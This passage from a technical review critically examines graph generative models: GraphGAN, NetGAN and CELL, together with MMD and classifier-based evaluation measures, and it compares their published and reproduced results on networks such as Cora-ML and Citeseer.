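| *d* | 2 | *c* to *a* to *d*, then back | 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.6 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.54 |
| *b* | 1 | *c* to *b*, then back | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 |

Both columns sum to 1, and Wang and colleagues prove that this holds for any tree. They work up from the leaves, showing that the probabilities of the nodes in a branch add up to the probability that the walk enters that branch.

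The GraphGAN paper also states, as a theorem, that *G*(*v*|*c*) decreases exponentially with the distance between the two nodes. In the proof, the probability of a node at distance *m* is a product of *m* + 1 factors. But each factor can be as large as 1, so a product of more factors is not necessarily smaller. In the first column, *d* is as probable as *a*, although it is twice as far away, and in the second it is nine times as probable. The vectors can produce the second case if the inner product of *g*<sub>a</sub> and *g*<sub>d</sub> exceeds that of *g*<sub>a</sub> and *g*<sub>c</sub> by 2.2. The decay is therefore a tendency that training can reverse. The proof does guarantee that a branch is never more probable in total than the larger branch that contains it.

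The shape of the tree affects the probabilities even before training. A search from node 1 in the six-person network puts nodes 2 and 3 below node 1, node 4 below node 3, and nodes 5 and 6 below node 4. The tree omits the edges 2–3 and 5–6. If all the vectors are equal, so that every available step is equally likely, node 2 has a probability of 1/2, node 3 has 1/4, and nodes 4, 5 and 6 have 1/12 each. Node 2 is twice as probable as node 3, although both are connected to node 1, because a walk that reaches node 2 can only turn back.

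Wang and colleagues also tested whether real connections become rarer with distance. They sampled a million pairs of nodes from each of two co-authorship networks, removed any edge between the two nodes, and measured the distance between them. The probability of an edge fell steeply as the distance grew. A straight line fitted its logarithm moderately well, with an *R*² of 0.831 for one network and 0.710 for the other, where 1 is a perfect fit. This supports favouring nearby nodes, at least in co-authorship networks, but the test did not involve a trained generator.

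### The cost of the trees

According to Wang and colleagues, computing one probability involves on the order of *d* log *V* nodes, where *d* is the average degree and *V* is the number of nodes. This assumes the trees are shallow, as they usually are in social and citation networks. If a network were one long chain, a path could pass through every node.

Building the trees takes longer, because every node needs its own tree, and the time grows with *dV*². For the larger of the two co-authorship networks, with 18,772 authors, the trees have up to 352 million entries in total. *A Robust and Generalized Framework for Adversarial Graph Embedding* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2021) criticises earlier GAN-based embedding methods for their complex frameworks and mentions graph softmax as one reason they are hard to train on large networks. In its method, the generator adds random noise to a node's vector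 and passes the result through a neural network, which outputs the vector of an imaginary neighbour. This vector can change by small amounts, so the method needs neither trees nor a policy gradient.

### What the original experiments found

Wang and colleagues compared GraphGAN with the embedding methods DeepWalk, node2vec, LINE and struc2vec. LINE places nodes close together if they share an edge or many neighbours, and struc2vec gives similar vectors to nodes with similar structural positions.

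GraphGAN tested link prediction on the two co-authorship networks, arXiv-AstroPh (astrophysics) and arXiv-GrQc (general relativity, with 5,242 authors). It hid 10 per cent of the edges, mixed them with an equal number of unlinked pairs, and trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, to distinguish the two groups using the node vectors. For node classification, it predicted bloggers' interests on BlogCatalog and the parts of speech of words in a Wikipedia network, training the classifier on 90 per cent of the nodes. The table gives each method's accuracy.

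| Method | arXiv-AstroPh (links) | arXiv-GrQc (links) | BlogCatalog (nodes) | Wikipedia (nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | 0.841 | 0.803 | 0.225 | 0.194 |
| LINE | 0.820 | 0.764 | 0.205 | 0.175 |
| node2vec | 0.845 | 0.844 | 0.215 | 0.191 |
| struc2vec | 0.821 | 0.780 | 0.228 | 0.211 |
| GraphGAN | 0.855 | 0.849 | 0.232 | 0.213 |

GraphGAN has the highest score in every column, but its lead over the best baseline is small, and the paper gives no error bars. On arXiv-GrQc, the lead of 0.005 over node2vec is about 15 of the roughly 2,900 test pairs, and the standard error of an accuracy measured on that many pairs is about 0.007. On arXiv-AstroPh, the lead is about 400 pairs out of 39,600, which is too many to explain by the choice of test pairs, although repeated training runs might still vary by that much. In node classification, the leads over struc2vec correspond to roughly four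 more bloggers and one more word classified correctly.

The gains in recommendation were much larger. Wang and colleagues took a million film ratings from the MovieLens website, treated ratings of four or five stars as edges between users and films, and hid a tenth of those edges. They then recommended to each user the unwatched films whose vectors had the highest inner product with the user's vector. GraphGAN's precision, the share of its top 20 recommendations that matched hidden edges, was 39 per cent higher than DeepWalk's and 125 per cent higher than node2vec's in relative terms. They call the improvements statistically significant but do not name a test.

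Some of this advantage may come from adapting GraphGAN to the task. For recommendation, Wang and colleagues changed the trees so that a walk from a user passes only through films, so the generator never picks another user instead of a film. The ranking also uses the same inner products of the generator's vectors that determine its relevance probabilities. The baselines were general embedding methods, none of them designed for recommendation.

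The settings favoured GraphGAN in the other tasks too. Wang and colleagues chose its settings by cross-validation, testing several values on held-out data, but left the baselines at their defaults. They also gave every method vectors of 20 numbers, whereas the later comparisons described below use 128. GraphGAN starts from vectors trained by another method, and Wang and colleagues supply a set with their code. The results tables do not include scores for these starting vectors, so readers cannot tell from them how much of GraphGAN's performance came from adversarial training.

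Another setting may have let test data influence training. The paper gives the number of real neighbours sampled for each node as the number of "positive samples in the test set". Taken literally, this means that training used the number of hidden edges at each node. "Test set" is more likely a mistake for "training set". The hidden edges of arXiv-GrQc touch at most 2,900 of its 5,242 nodes, so under the literal reading the discriminator would have no samples drawn for more than two fifths of the nodes. In node classification, GraphGAN trains on the whole network, so there are no hidden edges to count. The description published with the code does not settle the question, because it lists training and test data without explaining how the program samples them.

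In training on arXiv-GrQc, the discriminator's performance first rises and then gradually falls to just below 0.8, whereas in theory a GAN's discriminator should end up guessing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the generator, which continues to supply many unlinked pairs that the discriminator can recognise.

### Reproductions and later comparisons

One independent reimplementation, which also starts from pre-trained vectors, reports an accuracy of about 0.88 on arXiv-GrQc, higher than the published 0.849. It gives no results for node2vec or the other baselines, so it supports the published accuracy but not GraphGAN's lead over them.

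Later papers that use GraphGAN as a baseline report less favourable results for it. *Adversarial Directed Graph Embedding* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested link prediction after removing half of the edges. *Neighbor-Anchoring Adversarial Graph Neural Networks* (Liu, Fang and colleagues) tested node classification with only 20 labelled nodes per category, and added each node's features to its vector. Both studies averaged their results over ten runs. The network called Cora contains 23,166 papers in the first study and 2,708 in the second.

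| Comparison | Network | GraphGAN | DeepWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, AUC (%) | Cora | 51.6 | 84.9 |
| | Google web pages | 71.3 | 83.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, accuracy (%) | Cora | 58.8 | 73.8 |
| | Citeseer | 60.4 | 61.6 |
| | PubMed | 73.2 | 67.4 |
| | DBLP | 52.4 | 50.4 |

An AUC of 51.6 per cent is barely better than guessing. Zhu and colleagues used the original paper's settings for GraphGAN, apart from longer vectors. Since the original procedure starts with vectors that should already predict links fairly well, the low score suggests that training went wrong or that the set-up differed in some important way. The score is weak evidence of what a well-tuned GraphGAN could do on that network, but it shows that the published settings do not transfer reliably. GraphGAN could not run on their two largest networks, which have 75,879 and 465,017 nodes. A likely reason is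 that the resources needed for its trees grow quadratically with the number of nodes.

The results from Liu and colleagues are more informative about adversarial training because they pre-trained GraphGAN with DeepWalk, which makes their table close to a before-and-after comparison. After adversarial training, accuracy was 15 points lower on Cora and about 6 points higher on PubMed. The differences on Citeseer and DBLP are smaller than GraphGAN's standard deviation across runs. Adversarial training seems to help on some networks and hurt on others, and neither paper includes a way to predict which. A standard GNN did better than GraphGAN on all four networks, but it had the advantage of using the known categories while learning to represent each node.

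Both papers presented competing methods, so their authors had less reason to tune GraphGAN than their own models. Li and colleagues extend the method that Zhu and colleagues introduced, so the two papers' criticisms are not independent. The survey by Chen and colleagues might have offered a more neutral comparison, but it describes GraphGAN without including it in the experiments.

Liu and colleagues also object that a GraphGAN sample is only a vector, without the features and neighbours that a GNN would need to process it. This objection applies better to the discriminator, which uses only vectors. The generator picks existing nodes, so a different discriminator could use their features and neighbours. Wang and colleagues left other discriminators to future work.

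### Why the output is not a generated network

Generating a whole network from the generator's probabilities would require rules that Wang and colleagues do not provide, such as how many edges to give each node and what to do when the probabilities in the two directions differ. In the second version of the four-node example, *d* has a probability of 0.54 when the walk starts at *c*, but the same vectors give *c* a probability of only 0.06 when the walk starts at *d*, because a walk that reaches *a* will usually turn back to *d*.

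The journal version of the paper, *Learning Graph Representation with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2021), adds experiments on "graph reconstruction", which test whether a network's existing edges can be recovered from its node vectors. Reconstruction differs from generation, though the two are easily confused. A perfect reconstruction would be the original network, with an input overlap of 100 per cent, which NetGAN stops training early to avoid.

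Bojchevski and colleagues class GraphGAN with embedding methods that model the probability of each edge as a function of two node vectors, and they treat its GAN objective as another way to fit that function. They write that networks generated by such methods preserve none of the patterns found in real ones. Their evidence comes from one such method, the variational graph autoencoder (VGAE), which uses a GNN to produce the vectors and predicts edges from their inner products. They did not measure networks generated by GraphGAN, although a caption in their supplement mistakenly indicates that they did.

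## Comparisons of generated networks with the originals

Bojchevski and colleagues tested how closely NetGAN's networks match the originals on two citation networks, Cora-ML and Citeseer. They hid 15 per cent of each network's edges, trained NetGAN on the rest, generated five networks and averaged their statistics. They did the same with the older statistical models and with VGAE, which represents GraphGAN's family of embedding methods in this comparison. The table gives most of their results for Cora-ML, with the two density columns showing edges per 10,000 pairs of nodes.

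| Network | Input overlap | Largest degree | Triangles | Assortativity | Density between communities | Density within communities | Path length | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML itself | | 240 | 2,814 | −0.075 | 4.3 | 17 | 5.61 | |
| Configuration model | 1% | 240 | 322 | −0.030 | 16 | 2.8 | 4.38 | 7.50 |
| Cora-ML, partly rewired | 52% | 240 | 626 | −0.051 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 4.46 | 5.83 |
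| Degree-corrected block model | 11% | 165 | 1,403 | −0.052 | 6.7 | 12 | 5.12 | 3.36 |
| ERGM | 56% | 243 | 2,293 | −0.077 | 6.9 | 12 | 4.59 | 2.88 |
| BTER | 2% | 199 | 3,060 | 0.033 | 10 | 7.5 | 4.59 | 4.75 |
| VGAE | 0.3% | 13 | 14 | −0.009 | 14 | 3.2 | 5.28 | 5.88 |
| NetGAN, link-prediction stop | 39% | 199 | 1,410 | −0.060 | 6.5 | 13 | 5.17 | 3.00 |
| NetGAN, overlap stop | 52% | 233 | 1,588 | −0.066 | 6.0 | 14 | 5.20 | 1.75 |

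The last column gives each model's average rank for closeness to Cora-ML across eight statistics. Two of these, the clustering coefficient and the exponent of a power law fitted to the degrees, are not in the table. NetGAN at 52 per cent overlap ranks first on three statistics, second on four and third on triangles. Every baseline is far off on at least one statistic. BTER has about the right number of triangles but the wrong sign for assortativity, and ERGM's paths are a whole step too short. Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that the older models reproduce the properties built into them and do much worse on the others, while NetGAN does fairly well on all of them with none built in.

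An average rank does not show how large the errors are. NetGAN ranks third on triangles even though its output has 44 per cent fewer of them than the original network. Its clustering result depends on the unusual formula in its software, which divides by the number of claws. Applying the standard formula to the published counts of triangles and two-step paths moves NetGAN from first to fifth on clustering. Its average rank would then be about 2.25, still ahead of ERGM at 2.63, but by much less.

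ERGM, the closest rival, had an AUC close to 0.5, the score for guessing, when Bojchevski and colleagues used the same fitted model to predict the hidden edges. They take this as a sign of severe overfitting.

### How much of the resemblance is copied

A perfect copy of Cora-ML would match every figure in the first row, so some of NetGAN's success could come from the edges it copies. Bojchevski and colleagues tested this by keeping 52 per cent of the original edges and rewiring the rest at random while preserving every node's degree. The rewired network has 626 triangles, compared with 1,588 in NetGAN's, and over 50 per cent more edges between communities, so the edges NetGAN did not copy are far from random.

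The paper's main text describes the fixed edges in this control as those NetGAN's network shares with the original, but the supplement describes them as a random selection. The count of 626 triangles is about what a random selection would give. It would keep all three edges of about 14 per cent (0.52³) of the original triangles, or about 396, and the rewiring would create some more by chance. If NetGAN tends to copy edges from dense parts of the network, those edges would preserve more triangles than a random selection does, and the control may understate how much copying contributes.

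The degree-corrected block model is a stronger baseline. It produces 1,403 triangles with an 11 per cent overlap with the input, and NetGAN produces almost the same number with a 39 per cent overlap. The block model's other statistics are also close to NetGAN's at that overlap, except for the largest degree.

Tüzen, Langseth and Nørvåg (2026) ran NetGAN's published code for *Scalable Hierarchical Graph Generation via Soft Community Structure* and got networks with 85 per cent of the original number of edges, presumably because the program draws only as many edges as remain after it hides 15 per cent. The original experiments probably worked the same way, which counts in NetGAN's favour. The VGAE networks that Bojchevski and colleagues assembled by the same procedure have too few two-step paths for a network with 7,981 edges, but the count fits one with 85 per cent as many.

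Removing 15 per cent of the edges at random would leave about 61 per cent of the triangles in Cora-ML, or roughly 1,730, which is close to NetGAN's 1,588. Much of the apparent shortfall may therefore come from comparing a network trained on 85 per cent of the edges with the complete original. This problem does not apply to the configuration model or the partly rewired network, since their degrees match the full network exactly.

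### Whether more copying brings the statistics closer

Bojchevski and colleagues write that a higher overlap brings the generated network's statistics closer to those of the original. On Cora-ML, all eight statistics move closer when the overlap rises from 39 to 52 per cent. The pattern is less consistent on Citeseer, which has 2,110 papers and 3,757 links.

| Network | Input overlap | Triangles | Largest degree | Path length |
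|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer itself | | 451 | 77 | 10.33 |
| Citeseer, partly rewired | 42% | 54 | 77 | 6.14 |
| NetGAN, link-prediction stop | 42% | 316 | 54 | 8.28 |
| Citeseer, partly rewired | 76% | 207 | 77 | 6.85 |
| NetGAN, overlap stop | 76% | 227 | 63 | 7.68 |
| Degree-corrected block model | 7% | 257 | 53 | 7.75 |
| BTER | 2% | 449 | 70 | 5.66 |

As the overlap rises from 42 to 76 per cent, the largest degree, the assortativity and the community densities move closer to the original, but the triangle count and the path length move further from it. At 42 per cent, NetGAN makes nearly six times as many triangles as partial rewiring. At 76 per cent, it makes only 20 more, and each of the two counts has a standard deviation of 12 or 13. The heavily trained NetGAN therefore did little better on triangles than partial rewiring that kept three quarters of the edges, although it kept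 more of the community structure.

The hidden edges may explain part of the drop. Removing 15 per cent of Citeseer's edges at random would leave about 277 triangles. Longer training makes the output more like this reduced network, so its triangle count would approach 277 rather than the full network's 451, shown in the first row of the table.

### Predicting hidden edges

Link prediction is better evidence that NetGAN generalises, because copying the training edges cannot help find the hidden ones. The table gives AUC in per cent on the final test edges. NetGAN's two columns differ in the number of walks used to build the score matrix.

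| Network | Nodes | NetGAN, 500,000 walks | NetGAN, 100 million walks | node2vec | Degree-corrected block model | VGAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political blogs | 1,222 | 95.06 | 95.51 | 85.10 | 95.46 | 93.73 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 95.18 | 96.30 | 95.29 | 94.77 | 95.11 |
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 94.00 | 95.19 | 92.19 | 96.03 | 95.79 |
| DBLP | 16,191 | 82.45 | 86.61 | 96.41 | 97.05 | 96.38 |
| Cora | 18,800 | 82.31 | 84.82 | 98.52 | 98.01 | 97.59 |
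| PubMed | 19,717 | 87.39 | 93.41 | 96.49 | 96.76 | 94.50 |

On the three small networks, NetGAN predicts hidden edges as well as methods designed for link prediction. Its lead on Citeseer is about one percentage point, which is roughly the standard error of an AUC measured on the test's 188 or so hidden edges, so it is weak evidence that NetGAN is better there. All of NetGAN's scores are far above chance.

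NetGAN ranks last of the four methods in the table on the three large networks. On Cora, even the simple Adamic/Adar formula scores 93.00. It counts the neighbours two nodes share and gives more weight to those with few connections.

NetGAN probably has a lower AUC on Cora than on Cora-ML because its generator seldom or never visits some parts of the larger network. If three in ten hidden edges never appeared in the walks and the others ranked above every non-edge, the AUC would be 85 per cent, about what NetGAN scored on Cora. Large networks need more walks, but a shortage of walks can hardly be the whole explanation. A hundred million walks provide about 23,000 steps per edge in Cora, while 500,000 walks provide 940 per edge in Cora-ML and give a much better AUC.

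### Known probabilities and the noise vector

The true probability of each citation in Cora-ML is unknown, so Bojchevski and colleagues also trained NetGAN on a network whose edge probabilities they knew. They drew it from a degree-corrected block model, with 300 nodes in three communities. NetGAN's scores for pairs of nodes had a rank correlation of 0.998 with the true probabilities when the generated networks shared 42 per cent of their edges with the input network.

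This is a good result on an easy problem. Three communities and a popularity for each node determine all 44,850 probabilities, so a model that compresses the network heavily loses almost no information. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the probabilities, so it would still be perfect if NetGAN ranked the edges correctly but made every likely edge far too likely. The paper concludes that NetGAN did not overfit, but it does not report how much a second network drawn from the block model would have overlapped with the original.

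In the experiment with two noise numbers, Bojchevski and colleagues divided the noise values into a grid of 400 regions and generated 62,500 walks from each. Walks from some regions tend to start at popular nodes, and some regions produce networks with much more unequal degrees than others. Walks from opposite corners of the grid favour different communities. A network built from one region is therefore a distorted version of Cora-ML, and only walks drawn from the whole range give a degree distribution like the original's.

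Bojchevski and colleagues regard the gradual changes across the grid as evidence that the model maps parts of the noise space to particular properties. Some smoothness is expected anyway, since the generator's probabilities change continuously with its input. The correspondence between regions and communities is more informative, because NetGAN was trained without community labels. However, the maps do not measure how realistic the generated networks are.

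### Measures for collections of networks

NetGAN learns from one network, but most later generators learn from a collection of networks, such as thousands of molecules, and produce another collection, so researchers need to compare the two. *GraphRNN* (2018), which introduced a generator that adds one node at a time, also introduced what became the standard method for this comparison, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

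To calculate it, one first describes each network by a statistic, such as a histogram of its degrees. A kernel function *k* then measures how similar two descriptions are. If *x* and *x′* come from real networks and *y* and *y′* from generated ones, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The value is zero if the two sets have the same distribution, and it grows when networks resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set. A common kernel is exp(−(*x* − *y*)²/2σ²), where the width σ determines how different two descriptions must be to count as unrelated.

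The choice of width can determine which model scores better. Suppose all the real networks have an average degree of 4. Model A's networks always have an average degree of 5, while model B's have an average degree of 4 half the time and 7 the other half.

| Width σ | MMD² for model A | MMD² for model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.50 | B |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.08 | A |

Model B scores better with a narrow kernel because it is exactly right half the time, while model A scores better with a wide kernel, which mostly compares the averages. The values also shrink as the kernel widens, so a figure such as 0.04 can't be interpreted without the kernel's width.

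O'Bray, Horn and colleagues (2021) found the same thing with real generators when they compared three well-known ones in *Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models*. The papers that introduced these generators each used a different kernel, with widths they did not justify, and one of the kernels was not mathematically valid for MMD. On one set of artificial networks, any of the three generators could come first, depending on the kernel width and the number of bars in the histogram. O'Bray and colleagues recommend damaging real networks by known amounts, for instance by adding or removing edges, and choosing a kernel whose MMD rises steadily with the damage. They also recommend reporting the MMD between two sets of real networks, to show what a good score looks like.

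MMD on the usual statistics can also fail to detect a lack of variety. In *On Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models*, Thompson, Knyazev and colleagues (2022) grouped similar networks into clusters and gradually replaced the members of each cluster with copies of its central network. A good measure's score should worsen steadily as variety falls, but the usual degree, clustering and subgraph measures had rank correlations below 0.5 with the loss of variety. Computing the MMD from the output of an untrained GNN with random weights worked much better, with an average correlation of 0.95 across their tests of variety.

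Another approach is to train a classifier to distinguish real networks from generated ones. Krimmel, Hartout and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGraph Discrepancy*, turn the classifier's performance into a score from 0, when it cannot tell the two sets apart, to 1, when it always can. The underlying quantity is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\log_2 D(x)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\log_2(1 - D(x))] + 1$$

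Apart from the constants, this is the discriminator's objective in the original GAN, used here for evaluation after training. The score is the square root of this quantity, computed on networks the classifier has not seen. Krimmel and colleagues try several descriptions of the networks and use the one that best separates the two sets.

They varied how long they trained DiGress, a diffusion model that generates networks by removing noise step by step. Their score improved much more consistently with training than most versions of MMD. On a set of networks that can be drawn without crossing edges, DiGress scored 0.47 and AutoGraph, which writes a network as a sequence, scored 0.34. GRAN, an older generator that adds nodes in blocks, scored 0.995, which means the classifier almost always recognised its output. They did not test NetGAN.

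None of these measures suits NetGAN's usual task, because a dataset such as Cora-ML contains only one real network. *Beyond MMD* (2025) notes that MMD is designed to compare distributions, not individual networks. Krimmel and colleagues found MMD unreliable even with the 20 to 40 test networks typical of the field, and their own score stabilizes only above about 256.

### NetGAN against later generators

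In an early comparison, *Towards quantitative methods to assess network generative models*, Mostofi and Aliakbary (2018) trained a classifier to distinguish artificial networks they had created from imitations by NetGAN and two versions of GraphRNN. An accuracy of 50 per cent would mean that the imitations were indistinguishable from the originals. On networks in which new nodes attach to popular ones, the classifier was right 57 per cent of the time for NetGAN and 71 and 78 per cent for the two versions of GraphRNN. On networks of tight cliques, it was right 74 per cent of the time for NetGAN and 89 and nearly 100 per cent for GraphRNN.

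NetGAN does best in both comparisons, but a program that simply copied its input would have achieved the ideal score of 50 per cent. Mostofi and Aliakbary do not report how much NetGAN copied. NetGAN imitates one network at a time, so each network it generated probably shared many edges with a network in the real set. GraphRNN learns from a collection of networks and has less opportunity to copy.

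By 2026, such comparisons largely omitted GANs. Mao, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested three diffusion-type models and GraphRNN in *A Network Science Perspective on Evaluating Deep Graph Generative Models*. They left out GANs because they judged from the literature that diffusion models and models that build a network piece by piece "largely outperform" them. Two of the diffusion models, SparseDiff and EDGE, reproduced the real networks' properties best. GraphRNN's networks were much too large and sparse.

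That judgement does not apply directly to NetGAN's task. Mao and colleagues cut each large network into between 2,738 and 19,604 neighbourhoods and trained the models on these. A generator for the whole of Cora-ML has only one graph to train on, and diffusion models have had mixed results in that setting.

Tüzen and colleagues provide the most direct recent comparison. They ran NetGAN alongside several later generators that learn from one large network, and generated ten networks from each:

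- GraphMaker applies diffusion to the whole network.
- SaGess applies diffusion to small pieces of the network and joins the results using the original node numbers.
- LGSG also generates small pieces, but joins them by merging nodes with similar embeddings.
- SCHEMA, their own model, generates the edges within communities and then the edges between them.

Jaccard similarity measures how much a generated network copies the original. It is the number of edges the two networks share divided by the number of edges found in either. The table converts it to an approximate overlap with the original network. The other figures are the generated network's values divided by the original's, so 1 is ideal. "Mixing" is the number of edges between communities divided by the number within them.

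| Model | Triangles, Cora-ML | Triangles, Citeseer | Mixing, Cora-ML | Mixing, Citeseer | Input overlap, Cora-ML | Input overlap, Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree-corrected block model | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 10% | 14% |
| NetGAN | 0.49 | 1.02 | 1.81 | 1.47 | 27% | 34% |
| GraphMaker | 6.69 | 43.35 | 0.30 | 0.85 | not defined | not defined |
| SaGess | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 0.94 | 90% | 95% |
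| LGSG | 0.26 | 0.99 | 2.20 | 2.30 | not defined | not defined |
| SCHEMA | 0.28 | 0.36 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 7% | 18% |

The newer methods are not clearly better than NetGAN on these two networks. SaGess has the best statistics overall because it reproduces nearly the whole original. GraphMaker and LGSG number their nodes arbitrarily, so their overlap with the original cannot be calculated, but their statistics are mostly worse than NetGAN's. The version of GraphMaker in the table, which its developers consider the better of two, generated more than four times as many edges as the original on Citeseer.

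NetGAN reproduces community structure poorly in this comparison. It places too many edges between communities, and the number of these edges varies widely from one generated network to the next. The block model and SCHEMA do much better, but they start from the same division into communities that Tüzen and colleagues use to calculate the score. Both produce too few triangles, which theorems on models of this type help to explain.

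LGSG's result on Citeseer shows that a generated network can match the original on one statistic and differ greatly on another. Its networks have 99 per cent as many triangles as the original, but their clustering coefficient is only 4 per cent of the original's. They must therefore contain about 22 times as many two-step paths, so the triangles are part of a very different structure. A wrong statistic shows that a generated network is unrealistic in that respect, but a right one could come from a good model, a copy of the original or a coincidence.

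The new figures also bear on the claim that more copying brings the statistics closer to the original's. On Citeseer, NetGAN made 102 per cent of the original's triangles at an overlap of about 34 per cent. In the original paper, it made 70 per cent at an overlap of 42 per cent and 50 per cent at an overlap of 76 per cent. Although the data were prepared differently, the results together suggest that NetGAN makes fewer triangles on this network as it copies more. On Cora-ML, the corresponding triangle percentages are 49, 50 and 56, a slight rise.

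A low overlap with the original doesn't prove that a model is good either. The configuration model copies almost none of the original's edges, but it destroys the communities. NetGAN failed in another way on Amazon Photo, a network of 7,650 products with edges between those that customers often buy together. The networks it generated contained only about 5 per cent of the original edges, but any two of them shared nearly 90 per cent of their edges, so NetGAN was generating almost the same network every time.

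The generated network's triangle count was 88 per cent of the original's, but its clustering coefficient was only 4 per cent of the original's and its mixing ratio was 17.5 times too high. This suggests that the walks kept returning to a few nodes, which became very large hubs. The behaviour resembles mode collapse, which NetGAN's Wasserstein loss was supposed to prevent, although Tüzen and colleagues do not trace the cause. Sample overlap, the share of edges that two generated networks have in common, makes the problem obvious, but the original NetGAN experiments did not report this measure.

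Some models also failed on the larger networks. On a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, NetGAN ran out of memory on networks of 13,752 products and 89,250 images. SaGess did not finish either Amazon network within the 12-hour limit, and GraphMaker finished only the smaller one. The much older degree-corrected block model finished all five networks.

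## Ablation: what remains of NetGAN when the GAN is removed

NetGAN's training pushes the generator to imitate the original network's walks perfectly, yet even after long training, the networks it produces contain many new edges. Rendsburg and colleagues concluded that the narrow projection matrices, not the GAN, were responsible, and built a much simpler model around those matrices, called CELL (Cross-Entropy Low-rank Logits). CELL uses neither a GAN nor sampled walks. It trains in seconds instead of hours, and on several networks its output closely resembles NetGAN's.

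### Ruling out the other parts

Neither the random walks nor the final draw of edges explains the new edges. If the generator learned the walks perfectly, only the original edges would have scores above zero, and NetGAN would rebuild the original network.

The LSTM's memory could add noise, since ordinary random walks have no long-range patterns for it to learn. Rendsburg and colleagues thought something simpler could replace any such effect. That left the two projection matrices, which Bojchevski and colleagues had introduced to reduce computation.

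The projections limit the rank of the generator's scores. The rank of a table is the smallest number *H* for which every cell can be calculated from *H* values for its row and *H* values for its column, by multiplying matching values and adding the products. The table of scores for steps between nodes of Cora-ML could have a rank of up to 2,810. With NetGAN's default of 40 hidden units, its rank is at most 40 for any given state of the memory. Rendsburg and colleagues conjectured that this limit makes NetGAN generalise, and tested this by removing almost everything else from the model.

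### From NetGAN to CELL

The first simplification is to drop the memory. In an unbiased walk, the next step depends only on the current node, so the generator needs just one row of scores per node. Rendsburg and colleagues also drop the neural network between the two projections, on the assumption that it could have learned to pass its input through unchanged. The two matrices then give the probability of stepping from node *k* to node *l* directly:

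$$W = W_{\text{down}}W_{\text{up}}, \qquad P^*_{kl} = \frac{\exp(W_{kl})}{\sum_j \exp(W_{kj})}$$

Machine-learning researchers call the scores in *W* logits, hence CELL's name.

A GAN is useful when nobody can write down the probability of a sample. Here the formula gives the probability of every step, so a discriminator is unnecessary. CELL minimises the cross-entropy loss, which sums −log *P*\*<sub>kl</sub> over all steps in the training walks. A step that the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a step given 0.01 adds 4.6.

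The training walks are also unnecessary. Rendsburg and colleagues calculated that NetGAN samples 7.5 million walks of 15 steps to learn Cora-ML, or 112.5 million steps. The walks therefore cross each edge about 14,000 times on average, which brings the counts very close to the values they would reach with infinitely many walks.

Those values are easy to calculate, because a long unbiased walk crosses every edge equally often in both directions. In the network of six people, node 3 accounts for 3/14 of the visits and sends a third of them along each of its edges, which gives 1/14 per edge. Node 1 accounts for 2/14 and sends half along each edge, which also gives 1/14. The table of step counts is therefore proportional to the adjacency matrix *A*, and CELL's final objective is

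$$\min_W \; -\sum_{k,l} A_{kl}\,\log P^*_{kl} \qquad \text{subject to } \operatorname{rank}(W) \le H$$

For Cora-ML, Rendsburg and colleagues set *H* to 9, which gives CELL about 51,000 parameters. The NetGAN they trained for comparison has about 472,000 in its generator projections, which were wider than the default.

NetGAN next generates walks and counts the steps between each pair of nodes. CELL replaces this with another limit, that of an endless walk with the learned probabilities *P*\*. It solves π\*<sup>T</sup>*P*\* = π\*<sup>T</sup> for the stationary distribution π\*, the share of time that the walk would spend at each node, and scores a step from *k* to *l* as π\*<sub>k</sub>*P*\*<sub>kl</sub>. CELL then draws edges from these scores as NetGAN does.

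Suppose the low-rank table for the six people is slightly wrong. From node 3, it gives nodes 1, 2 and 4 a probability of 0.30 each and nodes 5 and 6 0.05 each. The row for node 4 has the mirror-image error, and the other rows are correct. The pair 3–5 then scores 0.010, compared with 0.063 for the real edge 3–4. Drawing seven edges in proportion to these scores, without requiring that every node receive one, would add at least one new acquaintance about 73 per cent of the time.

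Without the rank limit, these errors would disappear and the model would reproduce the original network. Apart from a constant, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and learned step probabilities, which measures how much they differ and is zero only when they are equal.

### Results on five networks

Rendsburg and colleagues trained both models on five networks until the output shared 51 to 57 per cent of its edges with the original. The results in the table are averages over five trials. RT-GOP is a network of retweets, and Web-Edu consists of links between the web pages of educational institutions.

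| Network | Triangles in original | Triangles, NetGAN | Triangles, CELL | AUC, NetGAN | AUC, CELL | Seconds, NetGAN | Seconds, CELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,802 | 1,461 | 1,396 | 0.950 | 0.938 | 7,478 | 21 |
| Citeseer | 483 | 361 | 106 | 0.951 | 0.858 | 4,654 | 10 |
| Political blogs | 60,873 | 37,849 | 49,366 | 0.950 | 0.949 | 55,276 | 15 |
| RT-GOP | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0.738 | 0.704 | 14,800 | 23 |
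| Web-Edu | 4,491 | 1,244 | 1,176 | 0.992 | 0.977 | 11,000 | 16 |

NetGAN took about 360 to 3,700 times as long to train as CELL, even though NetGAN ran on a GPU and CELL on a CPU. On Cora-ML, the two models' graphs are similar in maximum degree and characteristic path length as well as in triangle count. The maximum degree is 219 for NetGAN and 204 for CELL, compared with 238 in the original graph, and the characteristic path lengths are 5.13 and 5.26, compared with 5.63. The gap in AUC is little more than the sampling error expected with about 400 hidden edges.

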